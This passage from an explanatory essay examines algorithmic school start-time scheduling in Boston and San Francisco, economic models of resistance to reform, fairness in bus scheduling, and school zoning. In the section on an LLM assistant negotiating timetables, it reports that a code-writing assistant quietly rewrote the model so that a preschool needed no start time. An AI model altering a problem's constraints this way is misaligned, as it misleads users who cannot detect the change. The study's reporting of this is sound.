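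Goodman puts more weight on the consultation. She says the district asked people what they valued in the abstract but gave them almost no chance to engage with the model or adjust what it produced. The Boston Education Justice Alliance made a similar complaint at the time. It agreed that most parents at the meetings had supported later start times for high schools, but said that nobody had asked them about earlier start times for elementary schools and that none of them knew more schools overall would start at 7:30 or earlier. The School Committee's behaviour fits this explanation well. Its members voted unanimously for the goals, but some wanted to reconsider within a week of seeing the public's reaction to the timetable.

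The consultation's second fault was that it never asked families to choose among timetables the district could actually run. It asked them about broad goals that most people share and, in the 2016 survey, about particular times that the district could not afford. The district set aside the answers about times in favour of the goals. One parent at the 13 December meeting, quoted by Karp, objected that "you can't ask us what we want, then do what you want".

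Consulting families might not have saved the plan. Goodman allows that too many families may have found the change unacceptable however the district explained it, and that the losers from any redistribution will probably object. Officials had said beforehand that pleasing everyone was "mathematically impossible", and Bertsimas told K-12 Dive that it is hard to see the big picture "when your kids are affected negatively". There are formal models of why losers so often prevail. But this explanation, which concedes that some families had something to lose, explains too little of what happened in Boston. It predicts some opposition to almost any reform, including the many that survive, and it doesn't explain why organisations that wanted later high school start times, and spoke for families the plan was meant to help, joined the opposition.

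The remaining explanation, and the simplest, is that the plan was bad for many of the people who opposed it. This is hard to dispute for some families, such as those who would have needed two more hours of childcare every afternoon. A better explanation of what the algorithm was optimizing would not have solved that problem.

It is harder to say whether the plan was bad for families as a whole, because the model's cost term included buses but not childcare. After-school care at Manning Elementary cost $325 a month per child, or $3,250 for a ten-month school year. If about 4,600 more children had needed care at that price, their families would have paid as much as the district hoped to save, using the $15 million estimate. Much of the savings could therefore have been a transfer from parents to the district, though this rough calculation leaves out the value of teenagers' sleep, which may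 be large, and what the savings would have bought in classrooms.

The civil-rights groups also said that no research supported a 7:15 start for the youngest children and that almost no other American district started them that early. Chang maintained that younger pupils do better when they start earlier. Even if that is true in general, 7:15 could still be too early for a five-year-old.

This evidence suggests that the people who protested were those who faced real losses, and that many were surprised because the timetable didn't match the goals people had discussed. Misunderstanding probably made matters worse. Lawyers for Civil Rights' later *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Re-evaluation of Bell Times* supports this reading. In it, the NAACP branch and the Lawyers' Committee still wanted later high school start times, but asked the district to limit the disruption to pupils' jobs,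 activities and care of siblings, and not to balance its transport budget "on our youngest, most vulnerable children".

### How the designers saw it

In their 2019 paper, Bertsimas and colleagues present the School Committee's vote as a success, the first reform of start times in thirty years. They write that the district, facing protests from some families, "delayed" the plan to allow more time to adjust the weights and constraints. Chang wrote more plainly in his letter that the district had "decided not to implement" the proposed times for 2018–19 and would develop a new schedule for later years. "Delayed" fits the broader goal of changing start times, which the district still planned to pursue, but not the schedule families had seen. The paper is dated January 2019, four months after that schedule should have taken effect.

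The paper ends by arguing that an algorithm lets leaders base decisions on an objective standard that the community has agreed on, rather than on "the political whims of special interest groups". This fits poorly with its description of the families' concerns as legitimate, and with the NAACP's objections. But the worry behind the remark was serious. The designers point out that when a district changes times one school at a time, "the most vocal and best connected schools" may benefit most, and the correlation between income and start times suggests that Boston had this problem.

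An algorithm can protect quieter families from that kind of lobbying only if its goals include what matters to them, and choosing those goals is political. Sébastien Martin made a similar point in *Less Costly, More Equitable Bus Routes Possible, But Lack Political Will* (Sparks, 2019), saying that the algorithm "is not able to make a political decision" and can only show trade-offs.

The designers' view of Boston has since moved closer to Goodman's. In a 2025 article from UVA Darden, the business school where he now teaches, Arthur Delarue says that optimisation matters because a schedule must not sharply raise the cost of buses, but that it matters more to let the people who know a school district explore what is possible and what they want. In their 2026 paper, Drossman, Martin and their colleagues say the plan failed in Boston because stakeholders "felt excluded from the process".

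## Why people vote down reforms that bring more gains than losses

Boston families never voted on the new start times, but economists have modeled why voters often reject reforms that promise more gains than losses. In the best-known model, from *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991), sensible people vote against a reform that would benefit most of them because they don't know which of them it would harm.

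### Voting without knowing who will lose

Suppose 100 families vote on a reform. Forty of them know that they will gain 1 (a unit of money, say, or of convenience). Of the other 60, 20 will gain 1 and 40 will lose 1, but none of the 60 knows which group it is in. Each of them therefore expects

(20 × 1 − 40 × 1) / 60 = −1/3

and votes no. The reform fails by 60 votes to 40. Yet 60 families would have gained and 40 would have lost, for a net gain of 20. If every family had known its own result in advance, the reform would have passed by 60 to 40.

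The families in this example are not making a mistake. They care only about their average result, and they know exactly how many will gain and how many will lose. They would still vote against the reform even if they knew that most of them would be glad of it afterwards.

Fernandez and Rodrik were thinking mainly of free trade. Some people in protected industries would gain from lower tariffs by moving to another line of work, but they can't know this until they have paid the cost of trying. Authoritarian governments in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey opened up trade despite opposition from businesses, which later became the policy's strongest defenders.

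Uncertainty can also help a reform pass. Suppose 10 families know they will gain 9. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 9 and 70 will lose 2, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of the 90 expects to gain (20 × 9 − 70 × 2) / 90, or about 0.44, so all 100 vote yes. Then 70 families discover they have lost and can repeal the reform by 70 votes to 30, even though total gains exceed total losses by 130.

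The bias towards the status quo arises because people find out how they fare under a reform only if it goes ahead. They may then reverse it, but if they reject it at the first vote, they learn nothing that would change their minds.

Ciccone (2004), in a comment also called *Resistance to Reform*, argues that once a reform is in place, people move into the activities it rewards and then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it had they known in advance who would gain and who would lose. In a school district, families might choose schools for their new hours and arrange their jobs to match. Boston's old timetable, which had barely changed since 1990, could have gained support in the same way.

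Voters can also become wary of a policy because other people support it. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2025) show in *The Political Economy of Zero-Sum Thinking* that this can happen when some voters know more than others about who will benefit. A parent who hears that families at other schools are delighted with a new timetable might reasonably suspect that those schools got the better times.

### When losses weigh more than gains

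The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their present situation, and that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, a tendency called loss aversion. *Status Quo Bias, Policy Change, And Experiment*, from the economics newsletter Knowledge Problem, connects loss aversion to the common experimental result that people demand more money to give something up than they would pay to acquire it.

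In the first example, 60 families gain 1 and 40 lose 1, for a net gain of 20. If losses count double, the total is 60 − 80 = −20, so the reform looks harmful.

But loss aversion alone would not change the vote. If every family knew whether it would gain or lose, the 60 that gain would still vote yes. The 40 that lose would fight harder, which matters a great deal in a protest but not in a ballot, where each family has one vote.

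Loss aversion and uncertainty together can defeat a reform that would benefit most families. Suppose 40 of 100 families know they will gain from a reform. Of the other 60, 35 will gain and 25 will lose, but none knows which group it will be in. Each gain or loss is one unit. If the uncertain families weigh gains and losses equally, each expects to gain (35 − 25) / 60 = 1/6 of a unit, and the reform should pass unanimously. If they count losses double, each expects (35 − 50) / 60 = −1/4, and the reform fails by 60 to 40, although 75 families would have gained.

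### Why losers organise more easily

The economist Mancur Olson offered a different explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Putting pressure on politicians takes time and money, but everyone in a group shares the result whether or not they helped. Each member is tempted to leave the work to others, and the temptation is greatest in a large group whose members each have little at stake.

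Suppose a new timetable is worth $30 a year to each of 10,000 families and costs each of 200 others $1,000. The gains total $300,000 and the losses $200,000. If campaigning costs a family $100 in time and childcare, a family that gains from the timetable would spend more than the $30 it stands to win, while a family that loses has $1,000 at stake. Each of the 200 might also be tempted to leave the campaigning to the others, but in a smaller group it is easier to notice who stays home.

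In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, a voter who expects a slight loss counts as much as one who is certain of a large gain. They write that their result depends on people having no costless way to turn the strength of their preferences into political outcomes.

### Which explanation fits Boston

In Fernandez and Rodrik's main example, people oppose a reform because they can't tell whether they will lose from it, and many support it once they find out. In Boston, by contrast, parents broadly supported later high-school start times, and the School Committee approved the goals unanimously. The protests began when families learned their own schools' times, which ended the uncertainty about start times.

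The example of a reform that people approve and then repeal fits the order of events better, but it assumes that families knew the overall odds and thought them worth accepting. Many Boston parents didn't know they risked an early start, so they had never accepted that risk. The example also applies only if the losers are a majority, and it is unclear whether Boston's losers were.

Concentrated, visible losses better explain the timing and strength of the protests. A goal such as "more teenagers should start after 8:00" did not identify any family that would lose, but some parents learned from the list of start times that their child's day would begin two hours earlier. Those parents already saw one another at the school gate, so they didn't have to organise from scratch. According to Education Next's *Not So Apolitical, After All*, councillor Matt O'Malley had not seen parents mobilise in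 such numbers across the city in his seven years in office. Many families who stood to gain celebrated online, which took much less effort than spending an evening at a public meeting.

O'Malley's remark also shows where Boston doesn't fit Olson's theory. The parents who mobilised across the city were not a small group, and the plan changed the hours of most schools. The size of each family's loss seems to have mattered more than the number of families who lost. Loss aversion may have strengthened the reaction, but it's impossible to tell from Boston alone by how much, because the families with the largest losses also had the strongest practical reasons to protest.

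### Putting the largest losses into the model

If large losses for some families can lead people to reject a plan, designers can make the algorithm avoid those losses. One way is to penalise change, as Boston's model could have done. Ellen Goodman suggests in The Regulatory Review that the MIT team could have given stability extra weight for families with children at different schools. But a penalty on the total minutes of change can still leave one school with a very large change.

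Banerjee and Smilowitz (2019), in *Incorporating Equity into the School Bus Scheduling Problem*, developed models that focus on the school with the largest loss. They worked with an urban district that wanted small changes, evenly shared, and they expected such a timetable to have a better chance with the school board and the community. Their minimax model minimises

number of buses + φ × largest loss at any school

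where φ is a weight. In the simplest version, a school's loss is the number of minutes by which its start time changes. The district can also fix the number of buses and have the algorithm find the timetable with the smallest maximum loss.

Minimax accounts only for the worst-off school. The lexicographic minimax model corrects this by minimising the largest loss, then the second largest without increasing the largest, and so on. In this invented example, three timetables for three schools need the same number of buses.

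| Timetable | Change at each school (minutes) | Largest change | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30, 30, 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Y | 30, 10, 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Z | 35, 0, 0 | 35 | 35 |

Minimax ranks X and Y equally, although Y is plainly better. Lexicographic minimax selects Y. An algorithm that minimises total change selects Z, because Z makes a larger change at one school but none at the other two.

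### What fairness cost in the tests

Banerjee and Smilowitz tested the models on ten randomly generated districts based on their partner's data. Each had 15 schools, which could start between 8:15 and 9:20. When the algorithm minimised only the number of buses, its schedules needed 23 or 24. In districts where start times were already staggered, it moved them by an average of 30 minutes.

Lexicographic minimax cut the average disruption to 19 minutes with the same number of buses, so more than a third of the earlier disruption had saved no buses. Several timetables needed the same minimum number of buses, and an algorithm that counted only buses would not favor the least disruptive one.

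Extra buses reduced disruption further, but how much they helped depended on the district's existing timetable. The table gives the average change in minutes.

| Buses | All schools now start at 8:45: lexicographic minimax | All schools now start at 8:45: smallest total change | Start times already staggered: lexicographic minimax | Start times already staggered: smallest total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
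| Minimum | 21.1 | 19.8 | 19.2 | 16.9 |
| 1 extra | 19.7 | 17.0 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| 4 extra | 16.5 | 13.8 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 10 extra | 12.4 | 9.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In the staggered districts, one extra bus cut the average change in start times by more than half. Where every school started at 8:45, the average change under lexicographic minimax was still 12 minutes with ten extra buses, because a bus can serve several schools only if they start at different times.

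Minimising total change always gave an average change at least as low as lexicographic minimax did, but it spread the changes less evenly. With eight extra buses in the 8:45 districts, it left more schools' start times unchanged and moved some by 30 or 35 minutes.

A district can also cap how far any school's start time moves. Banerjee and Smilowitz measured the effect of a cap by its "price of fairness", the percentage increase in buses over the fewest possible. If the minimum is 24 and the capped timetable needs 30, the price is 25%. In tests that also limited each district to three different start times, tight caps had a high price of fairness if all schools had been starting together. Even so, in a district where every school started at 8:45, a timetable with a 15-minute cap could save more than $750,000 a year compared with the existing one.

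If every school started at 9:20, the latest time allowed, schools could only move earlier, and capping changes at 15 minutes saved no buses. In districts with staggered start times, the price of fairness was lower, but there was also less money to save.

These districts were much smaller than Boston, and no school in them could move by more than 65 minutes. The models also give every school equal weight, whether it has 100 pupils or 1,000. Minutes are only a proxy for how much a change burdens families.

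Designers can adjust the proxy to reflect what families fear most. In a further test with 30 schools, Banerjee and Smilowitz gave more weight to a move to an earlier start time than to an equal move to a later one. A move half an hour later scored 6, and a move half an hour earlier scored about 9.4. Boston parents, many of whom objected to 7:15 starts, might have wanted a larger gap.

### Phasing in and compensation

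City councillor Michelle Wu proposed phasing in the new times by limiting each school's change to one hour per year. A school moving from 9:30 to 7:15 would have taken three years, so its families could have planned ahead or chosen another school. Any high school that started later than 7:00 could still have moved past 8:00 in the first year. The MIT team could have used its algorithm to calculate how many extra buses the phase-in would need.

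San Francisco phased in a small part of its new timetable. Three K-8 schools moved to a 9:30 start in 2022, a year after the others, according to SFUSD (2022).

Phasing in a reform gives opponents several chances to stop it before its benefits arrive. Fernandez and Rodrik's model also suggests that people won't go to the trouble of adapting to a reform they expect to be temporary. A parent who thinks the district will drop the plan next year has little reason to negotiate new working hours. The model therefore favours large reforms over small ones, though Fernandez and Rodrik note that a large reform may harden resistance among people who dislike risk.

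Compensation can offset the losses. In the first example, if each of the 60 winners paid 0.7, each of the 40 losers would receive 1.05, and every family would be better off. But once the reform is in place, the winners are a majority and can vote to stop paying. Losers who foresee this have good reason to oppose the reform even if they are promised generous compensation.

A school district can compensate losers more easily than a government opening up trade, because the timetable shows which schools lose most. Boston intended to spend its savings in classrooms, which would have benefited pupils generally, including those whose families lost nothing. Free after-school care at the schools with the earliest dismissals would have reached more of the families who lost out. A contract for that care, signed before the change, would also have been harder to withdraw than funding in next year's budget.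 But paying for childcare would not have helped a medically fragile child get ready for a 7:15 start.

### Bias or a real cost

Even a formal model may not separate status quo bias from real costs that a policy's designers left out. *Strategic Inertia and Institutional Change* (2026), a mathematical model of how people abandon old habits, uses one penalty for leaving the status quo to represent both psychological attachment and transaction costs. The model can therefore predict that people will keep the status quo, but it can't show whether they are right to do so.

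Experiments can separate bias from practical reasons for keeping the status quo by removing those reasons. In *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020), two-thirds of participants chose the safer of two lotteries when neither was the default. When the riskier lottery was the default, two-thirds kept it, although its average payoff was no higher. Participants had not arranged jobs or childcare around the default, so their preference for it looks like real bias.

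A school timetable is different because families have organized their lives around it. *Status Quo Bias in Users Information Systems (IS) Adoption and Continuance Intentions* (2022), a review of why people resist new software, lists transition and uncertainty costs among the reasons people prefer the status quo. A parent who gives up a good job to meet a 1:55 dismissal has incurred a transition cost, so it would be a mistake to call that parent's objection a bias.

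Some transition costs happen only once, while a reform's benefits can last for decades, but the families who pay those costs may not benefit for long enough to recover them. Suppose a new timetable costs a family $2,000 in the first year and then saves it $300 a year. The family needs almost seven years of savings to break even, and elementary school usually lasts six years. Every family with a child just starting school would then be right to oppose the change, even though it may be worthwhile for the city.

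Evidence from San Francisco suggests that people can dislike a change even when they like the new time. *Georgia Tech's Surprise?* (2023), a student poster analysing the city's survey of families, found that parents who got their first-choice time rated the new hours 4.09 out of 5 on average, but even these parents were less satisfied when their start time changed. The poster seems to measure changes towards later hours, so part of the effect may be a dislike of late starts. It also can't separate attachment to the old routine from the effort of building a new one.

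Experience after a reform can also show whether opponents' fears were justified. Some Boston families worried that later high-school hours would interfere with sports. California later required most high schools to start no earlier than 8:30. The most concerning finding in a California School Boards Association (2024) survey of school leaders was that many pupils in sports and other activities were missing lesson time. Better sleep may outweigh this loss, but a model that counts only sleep and buses would leave it out.

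In Boston, the best available way to tell a real loss from bias is to check whether an objection names something specific that the family would lose. Many of the complaints about childcare and work did. The Boston Education Justice Alliance, in a statement published by the Boston Teachers Union, said the change would be an inconvenience for some parents and a "severe hardship" for others. Bias probably made some of the inconveniences feel worse than they were. The district could have asked about the hardships and included them in the objective function before it published the timetable.

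## How San Francisco changed its start times with a similar algorithm

In December 2020, San Francisco's school district asked Arthur Delarue, one of the designers of Boston's plan, to help change its start times. He worked with Sébastien Martin, another designer of the Boston plan, and Zhen Lian, then a doctoral student at Cornell. The new times took effect on 16 August 2021. SFUSD's *School Start and End Times for 2025-26* shows that nearly all the city's elementary, middle and high schools still used the same three start times four years later.

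A new state law, SB 328, required middle schools to start no earlier than 8:00 and high schools no earlier than 8:30 from 1 July 2022. Before the pandemic, San Francisco's schools started at 19 different times between 7:40 and 9:30, according to an SFUSD press release (2021). The district also wanted every school to start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, so that one bus could serve three schools in a morning.

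### Thousands of good timetables

Delarue told UVA Darden that this time the team wanted solutions that were "not necessarily 'the best', but simply 'good enough'". The researchers used a much simpler estimate of bus costs than they had in Boston, so a computer could produce an optimised timetable in tens of seconds instead of 30 minutes. In an eight-hour day, an official could see 960 timetables at 30 seconds each, compared with 16 at 30 minutes each.

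A rough cost estimate is more likely to rank two timetables in the wrong order. This matters a lot if the aim is to find the cheapest timetable, but much less if the aim is to find many that the district can afford. An error of one or two buses might change which timetable comes first on a long list of affordable ones, but still leave nearly all of them on the list.

The team narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand good timetables and built a Google spreadsheet in which officials could tick the constraints they wanted. Hypothetically, suppose the spreadsheet holds 3,000 timetables, and the cheapest costs $20 million a year in busing. An official ticks a box to keep one school at 9:30, and 900 timetables remain. The official then ticks a second box to stop any elementary school's start time from moving by more than 50 minutes, and 40 remain. If the cheapest of those costs $20.3 million,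 the two conditions add $300,000 a year, and the official can decide whether they are worth it. If no timetable meets all the conditions, the official has to give up at least one of them.

The district wanted the new timetable to cut spending on buses, start older pupils later, give teachers a weekly early-release day for planning and training, and minimise changes for families, especially at elementary schools. None of Boston's four main goals was about limiting changes for families.

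SFUSD says there were about 10⁶² possible timetables, which is roughly the number for 130 schools with three choices each. But under the district's guiding principles, middle schools would start at 9:30 and most high schools at 8:40, so the main choice left was when each elementary school should start. With 64 elementary schools, the number in 2025–26, there would still be about 3 × 10³⁰ possibilities. District leaders reviewed the scenarios that met their goals and adjusted them to suit particular schools. The timetable they chose gave many neighbouring elementary schools the same finishing time so that teachers could attend training together.

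### Why the researchers put tools before speed

An earlier abstract of *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, the team's paper on San Francisco, describes a "chicken-and-egg dilemma". Officials need researchers to calculate a timetable, but the researchers need officials to tell them what it must achieve, so each group has to wait for the other.

In the paper's mathematical model of two such teams, reducing their dependence on each other matters more than making either team more productive. According to UVA Darden, this means that better interactive tools are a wiser investment for a school district than faster algorithms.

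As an invented example, suppose officials must settle 20 questions, such as whether the high schools could start at 9:30. Each question takes the officials half a day to consider and the researchers half a day to answer, plus two days of waiting for a meeting. The work takes 20 × 3 = 60 days. If both teams worked twice as fast, it would take 20 × 2.5 = 50 days. If officials could instead settle 15 of the questions alone with a spreadsheet, in half a day each, it would take 15 × 0.5 + 5 × 3 = 22.5 days.

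The advantage depends on most of the delay coming from the teams waiting for each other, and on officials being able to answer most questions themselves. If every question needed a change to the model, the spreadsheet would save no time. Speed still matters up to a point, since few officials would explore many options with a tool that took half an hour to respond.

### What changed in the schools

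*Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* reports that the district updated the schedules of all 133 schools. Every schedule did change, because each school gained a weekly early-release day, but many kept their old start times. SFUSD gave these figures for 127 schools in May 2021.

| Change in start time | Number of schools |
|---|---|
| None | 48 |
| Less than 10 minutes | 9 |
| 15 to 30 minutes | 18 |
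| 40 to 50 minutes | 37 |
| An hour or more | 15 |

The median change in San Francisco was between 15 and 30 minutes, and only 12% of the schools moved by an hour or more. In Boston the median was an hour, so at least half of the schools would have moved by an hour or more. San Francisco's earliest start, 7:50, was slightly later than its earliest start before the pandemic, whereas many of Boston's elementary schools would have moved to 7:15.

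Some San Francisco families still have school hours that Boston parents would have disliked. In 2025–26, 27 of the 64 elementary schools start at 7:50 a.m. and finish at 2:05 p.m., or at 12:50 p.m. on Wednesdays.

The district expected to save about $3 million a year on buses. It said the most dramatic changes could have saved $5.1 million, so it expected to give up about 40% of the available savings to meet its other goals. The researchers later put the actual savings at more than $5 million, and UVA Darden puts them at nearly $5.5 million. These figures match or exceed the district's forecast for the most dramatic option, so either the district underestimated the savings or the later figures include savings that its forecast left out.

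### What the 2022 survey found

SFUSD reports that in April 2022 it invited all elementary and K-8 families and staff to take a three-minute survey through single-use links. This included parents of younger children, who had been the angriest group in Boston, but excluded families whose children were all in high school, although later high-school hours were a main purpose of the reform.

The paper's abstract refers to a survey of about 27,000 parents and staff. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) gives the number as "nearly 28,000" and says that a majority approved of the changes. These figures are almost certainly the number of people invited to take the survey, not the number who answered. The Georgia Tech student poster that analyses the survey reports 6,304 responses, with response rates below 50% at every school. At those rates,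 the district would have had to invite at least 54,000 elementary and K-8 families and staff to get 27,000 responses, but it has only a little over 50,000 pupils in all grades. If it invited 27,000 people, about 23% responded.

Of those who responded, 531 left the satisfaction question blank. The other 5,773 rated the new times 3.26 on average, slightly above the neutral 3 on a scale from 1 (very unsatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied). A bare majority of those who gave a rating would be about 2,900 people, or 11% of those invited.

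| Race or ethnicity | Average satisfaction (1–5) |
|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaskan Native | 2.90 |
| African American | 2.98 |
| Declined to state | 3.11 |
| Filipino | 3.14 |
| White | 3.24 |
| Two or more races | 3.25 |
| Asian | 3.41 |
| Pacific Islander | 3.68 |

Two groups were, on average, slightly dissatisfied. African American parents were also less satisfied than others among those who got their first-choice time, so the hour their school started can't fully explain the difference. (The poster treats Hispanic or Latino as a separate characteristic and gives no average for it.)

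In case some groups had answered more than others, the analysis weighted each group by its share of the district's population. Correcting separately for race, English-learner status, special education status and school raised the average by no more than 0.04 each time. This method assumes that people who didn't reply felt the same as those in their group who did, which may be wrong. Satisfaction tended to be slightly lower at schools with higher response rates, which hints that unhappy people were more likely to answer. If so, the survey may understate how content families were.

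Parents' ratings depended most on whether they got the start time they wanted. The average rating was 4.09 among parents who got their first choice, 2.73 among those who got their second, and 1.84 among those who got their third. If everyone who gave a rating belongs to one of these groups, the overall average of 3.26 means that between 39% and 63% got their first choice. Picking start times at random would have given about a third of parents their first choice.

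That comparison probably makes the timetable look better than it was, because parents named their favourite time after living with the new hours for most of a school year. A parent who had rearranged a job around an 8:40 start might well have come to prefer it. Ciccone described this process, in which people adapt to a reform and then want to keep it.

Parents also disliked later starts. Each minute that a school's start moved later was associated with a drop of 0.031 points in satisfaction, or about 0.9 points for half an hour. Elementary parents in San Francisco therefore had a rather different complaint from the one in Boston, where the loudest protests were about early starts.

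The paper presents the survey as evidence that its approach worked. The survey is reasonable evidence that most of the elementary families and staff who replied found the timetable tolerable, but much weaker evidence that interactive optimization was the reason, because there was no similar district that changed its times in the same year without the tool to use for comparison.

### Other reasons the plan survived

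The state law is another possible explanation. Boston could withdraw its new timetable and keep the old one, but San Francisco's old timetable broke the new law, so opponents would have had to propose another way to comply. But the law doesn't explain the whole plan. It required no change at elementary schools and would have allowed middle schools to start at 8:00 instead of 9:30. The district also acted a year before the deadline.

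The pandemic had already disrupted the routines that new start times usually upset. By May 2021, schools had not used their old hours for more than a year, and most had changed their schedules once for remote teaching and again when pupils returned. Families would have to make new childcare and work arrangements that autumn whatever the district did. Delarue called it an opportunity "to start with a clean slate". The earlier disruption may be why the district could announce the times on 25 May, less than three months before they took effect, even though nine months' notice had not been enough in Boston.

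But the plan was also easier to accept. The district had made limiting disruption one of its goals, and most schools moved by half an hour or less. Even with a state law and a pandemic, parents might have fought a plan that sent thousands of young children to school at 7:15. The smaller changes explain the plan's acceptance at least as well as the law or the pandemic does. The spreadsheet may have helped keep the changes small, because it let officials see how much stability they could get without giving up too much on other goals. But they could also have asked the researchers to put a weight on disruption without using a spreadsheet, as Boston could have done.

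San Francisco also didn't test Ellen Goodman's proposal for Boston, which was to let families explore the options. Drossman and colleagues, who include Martin, write that parents and principals were among the stakeholders who used the interactive tools, but the district's own account mentions only input from its staff and adjustments by its leaders. If parents used the spreadsheet at all, they don't seem to have had much control over the result. In April 2022, eight months after introducing the new times, the district asked families generally what they thought of them.

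### Replacing the spreadsheet with a conversation

A spreadsheet of tick boxes covers only the questions that its designers expected. Drossman and colleagues tested whether people could instead describe what they wanted to a language model, which would change the optimisation problem, solve it and report the result. They used the ten-school example from San Francisco.

The researchers simulated the stakeholders because testing with real people is slow and hard to repeat. They wrote 109 sets of preferences and combined each with two styles of speaking, vague or precise, and two kinds of feedback about how good a timetable was, which made 436 simulated stakeholders. Each had a role, such as parent or transport coordinator. A vague stakeholder might complain that mornings were hard for families, while a precise one might ask for fewer than 2,100 pupils in the busiest slot.

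Each stakeholder scored a timetable by the formula

U = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃

where the weights w add up to 1. The first term, f₁, is 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on the start time of the stakeholder's own school. The second is 1 if the number of pupils in the busiest slot is below the stakeholder's limit, and 0 otherwise. The third does the same for the average change in start times. Suppose a parent's weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. A timetable that gives her school her second-favourite time and meets her limit on the busiest slot, but changes start times too much, scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.45. A conversation succeeded only if it found a timetable with the highest score that any of the 59,049 could give her.

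The default timetable was already the best possible for 8% of the stakeholders. A single exchange succeeded 17% of the time, a small gain over that baseline, while a full conversation succeeded 65% of the time. When the researchers told the stakeholders to put everything relevant into their first message, a single exchange still succeeded only 26% of the time, partly because stakeholders often did not mention a concern until a proposed timetable made it matter. For example, a stakeholder might ask for a later start, and object to crowding in the busiest slot only after seeing that the later start had caused it. Conversations succeeded 73% of the time with precise speakers and 57% with vague ones.

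The design of the assistant mattered too. The table compares four versions that used the same language model, GPT-4.1.

| Version of the assistant | Conversations that found the best timetable |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot that writes its own code | 31% |
| Also has a description of the problem and a starting model | 50% |
| Also receives each solution as a readable timetable | 55% |
| Uses four fixed tools instead of writing code | 65% |

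The four tools let the assistant fix or forbid a school's start time, change a weight, put a limit on a goal, and remove a constraint. They prevented errors that a stakeholder could not have noticed. In one conversation, an assistant that wrote its own code suggested letting some schools go without a start time. The simulated principal of Everett Middle School agreed to continue, and the assistant rewrote the model so that one preschool didn't need a start time. The four tools made this kind of change impossible. When the assistant using them could not start Everett at 9:30 and keep the average change below 16 minutes, it reported the conflict and offered three ways around it.

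The ordinary chatbot succeeded 45% of the time with GPT-5, and the version with fixed tools succeeded 63% of the time. Stronger models have come out since, so a purpose-built assistant's advantage on a problem this small may have shrunk further. The advantage could be larger with 133 schools, because the ordinary chatbot often tried timetables one by one, which would not work with so many possible timetables.

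Unlike real parents, the simulated stakeholders could use a program to check whether a timetable was the best one for them. A more basic limitation is that each stakeholder negotiated alone, while a district has to adopt one timetable for everybody. The researchers built the 109 sets of preferences around different timetables, so what was best for one stakeholder was not best for another. Helping 436 people discover what they want is useful, but the district still has to decide whose wishes should prevail.

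### Drawing school zones with the people affected

In December 2020, San Francisco's Board of Education approved a policy under which families would choose among the elementary schools in their zone. In *Optimization Meets Participation* (2025), Jeloudar, Lo and Mentzer describe working with the district on possible zone boundaries and propose a way to combine different people's wishes.

The team found that people struggled to list their requirements in advance. Some depended on local geography, such as a hill or a motorway that children would have to cross, and became clear only when somebody saw a zone on the wrong side of it. The team therefore used a loop in which a stakeholder states some constraints, the algorithm draws maps that satisfy them, and the stakeholder revises the constraints after seeing the maps. Each session produces a set of good maps with different trade-offs.

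The algorithm assigns each small area of the city to exactly one zone. To keep each zone in one piece, it requires that a zone can include an area only if it also includes a neighbouring area that is no further from the zone's centre. San Francisco has about 6,000 census blocks, too many to assign directly, so one version of the method first solves the problem with 59 large areas and uses the result as the starting point for a finer map. With the large areas, the basic model took about one minute to draw four zones and 20 minutes to draw 14.

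Next, the researchers simulate which schools families would choose within each zone and how the district would assign the pupils. Stakeholders can then rate the maps, and the district can use standard methods from social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, to combine their ratings. People may still disagree about which method to use.

In simulations, maps with six large zones reduced both the number of higher-poverty schools and the share of historically underserved pupils in them. Maps with 18 small zones generally kept pupils closer to home but did not reduce segregation compared with the existing policy. In a talk also titled *Optimization Meets Participation*, Lo describes using language models to turn what people say into constraints, and reports that the approach has supported preliminary discussions in San Francisco.

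Early versions of these tools helped win approval for the zones in 2020 by showing that the policy could serve all of the district's main goals. But the policy the board approved did not specify boundaries. As Jeloudar and colleagues observe, this deferred the hardest arguments until somebody proposed a map, much as Boston's School Committee had approved a list of goals before families saw the start times. The district planned to introduce the zones in 2024–25 but later delayed them beyond 2026–27.

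Other districts face similar difficulties. *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* (2025) presents a method that found plans with more socioeconomic integration, efficient transport and stable transitions between schools, goals that people often assume conflict. It also describes how hard it is for local officials to build the political will for any change. San Francisco used interactive tools for both its start times and its zones, but only the start times took effect. The two projects differed in many ways, including how much each would have changed for families. One difference is that state law set a deadline for the start times, while the district could keep postponing the zones.

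## Plans that were optimal only under the model's assumptions

San Francisco wanted its school zones to replace an assignment algorithm that economists have often presented as optimal. The algorithm has stronger mathematical guarantees than most public policies, but these guarantees help families much less if they don't know the schools, can't reach them or don't trust the process enough to rank schools honestly. England's exam regulator and Louisville's school district also adopted plans that depended on assumptions about people and places, and both plans failed within days of taking effect.

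### How San Francisco matches pupils to schools

San Francisco families can rank any number of schools across the city. When too many pupils want a school, a priority order decides who gets in. According to Robertson and colleagues, elementary schools put the younger siblings of current pupils first, followed by children from "CTIP1" areas, the neighbourhoods whose schools have the lowest test scores. A lottery decides between pupils with the same priority.

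The district uses a variant of the Top Trading Cycles algorithm. Each pupil points to their favourite school that still has a seat, and each school points to the remaining pupil with the highest priority there. Following these links from pupil to school to pupil eventually leads into a loop. Every pupil in the loop gets the school they are pointing to, and the algorithm repeats the process with the remaining pupils and seats.

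In this invented example, three schools have one seat each.

| Pupil | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Pine | Oak | Elm |
| Ben | Oak | Pine | Elm |
| Chloe | Oak | Pine | Elm |

Oak's priority order is Ana, Chloe, Ben, and Pine's is Ben, Chloe, Ana. Ana points to Pine, Pine to Ben, Ben to Oak, and Oak back to Ana. Ana therefore gets Pine and Ben gets Oak, as if they had traded their claims. Chloe gets Elm, the only school left.

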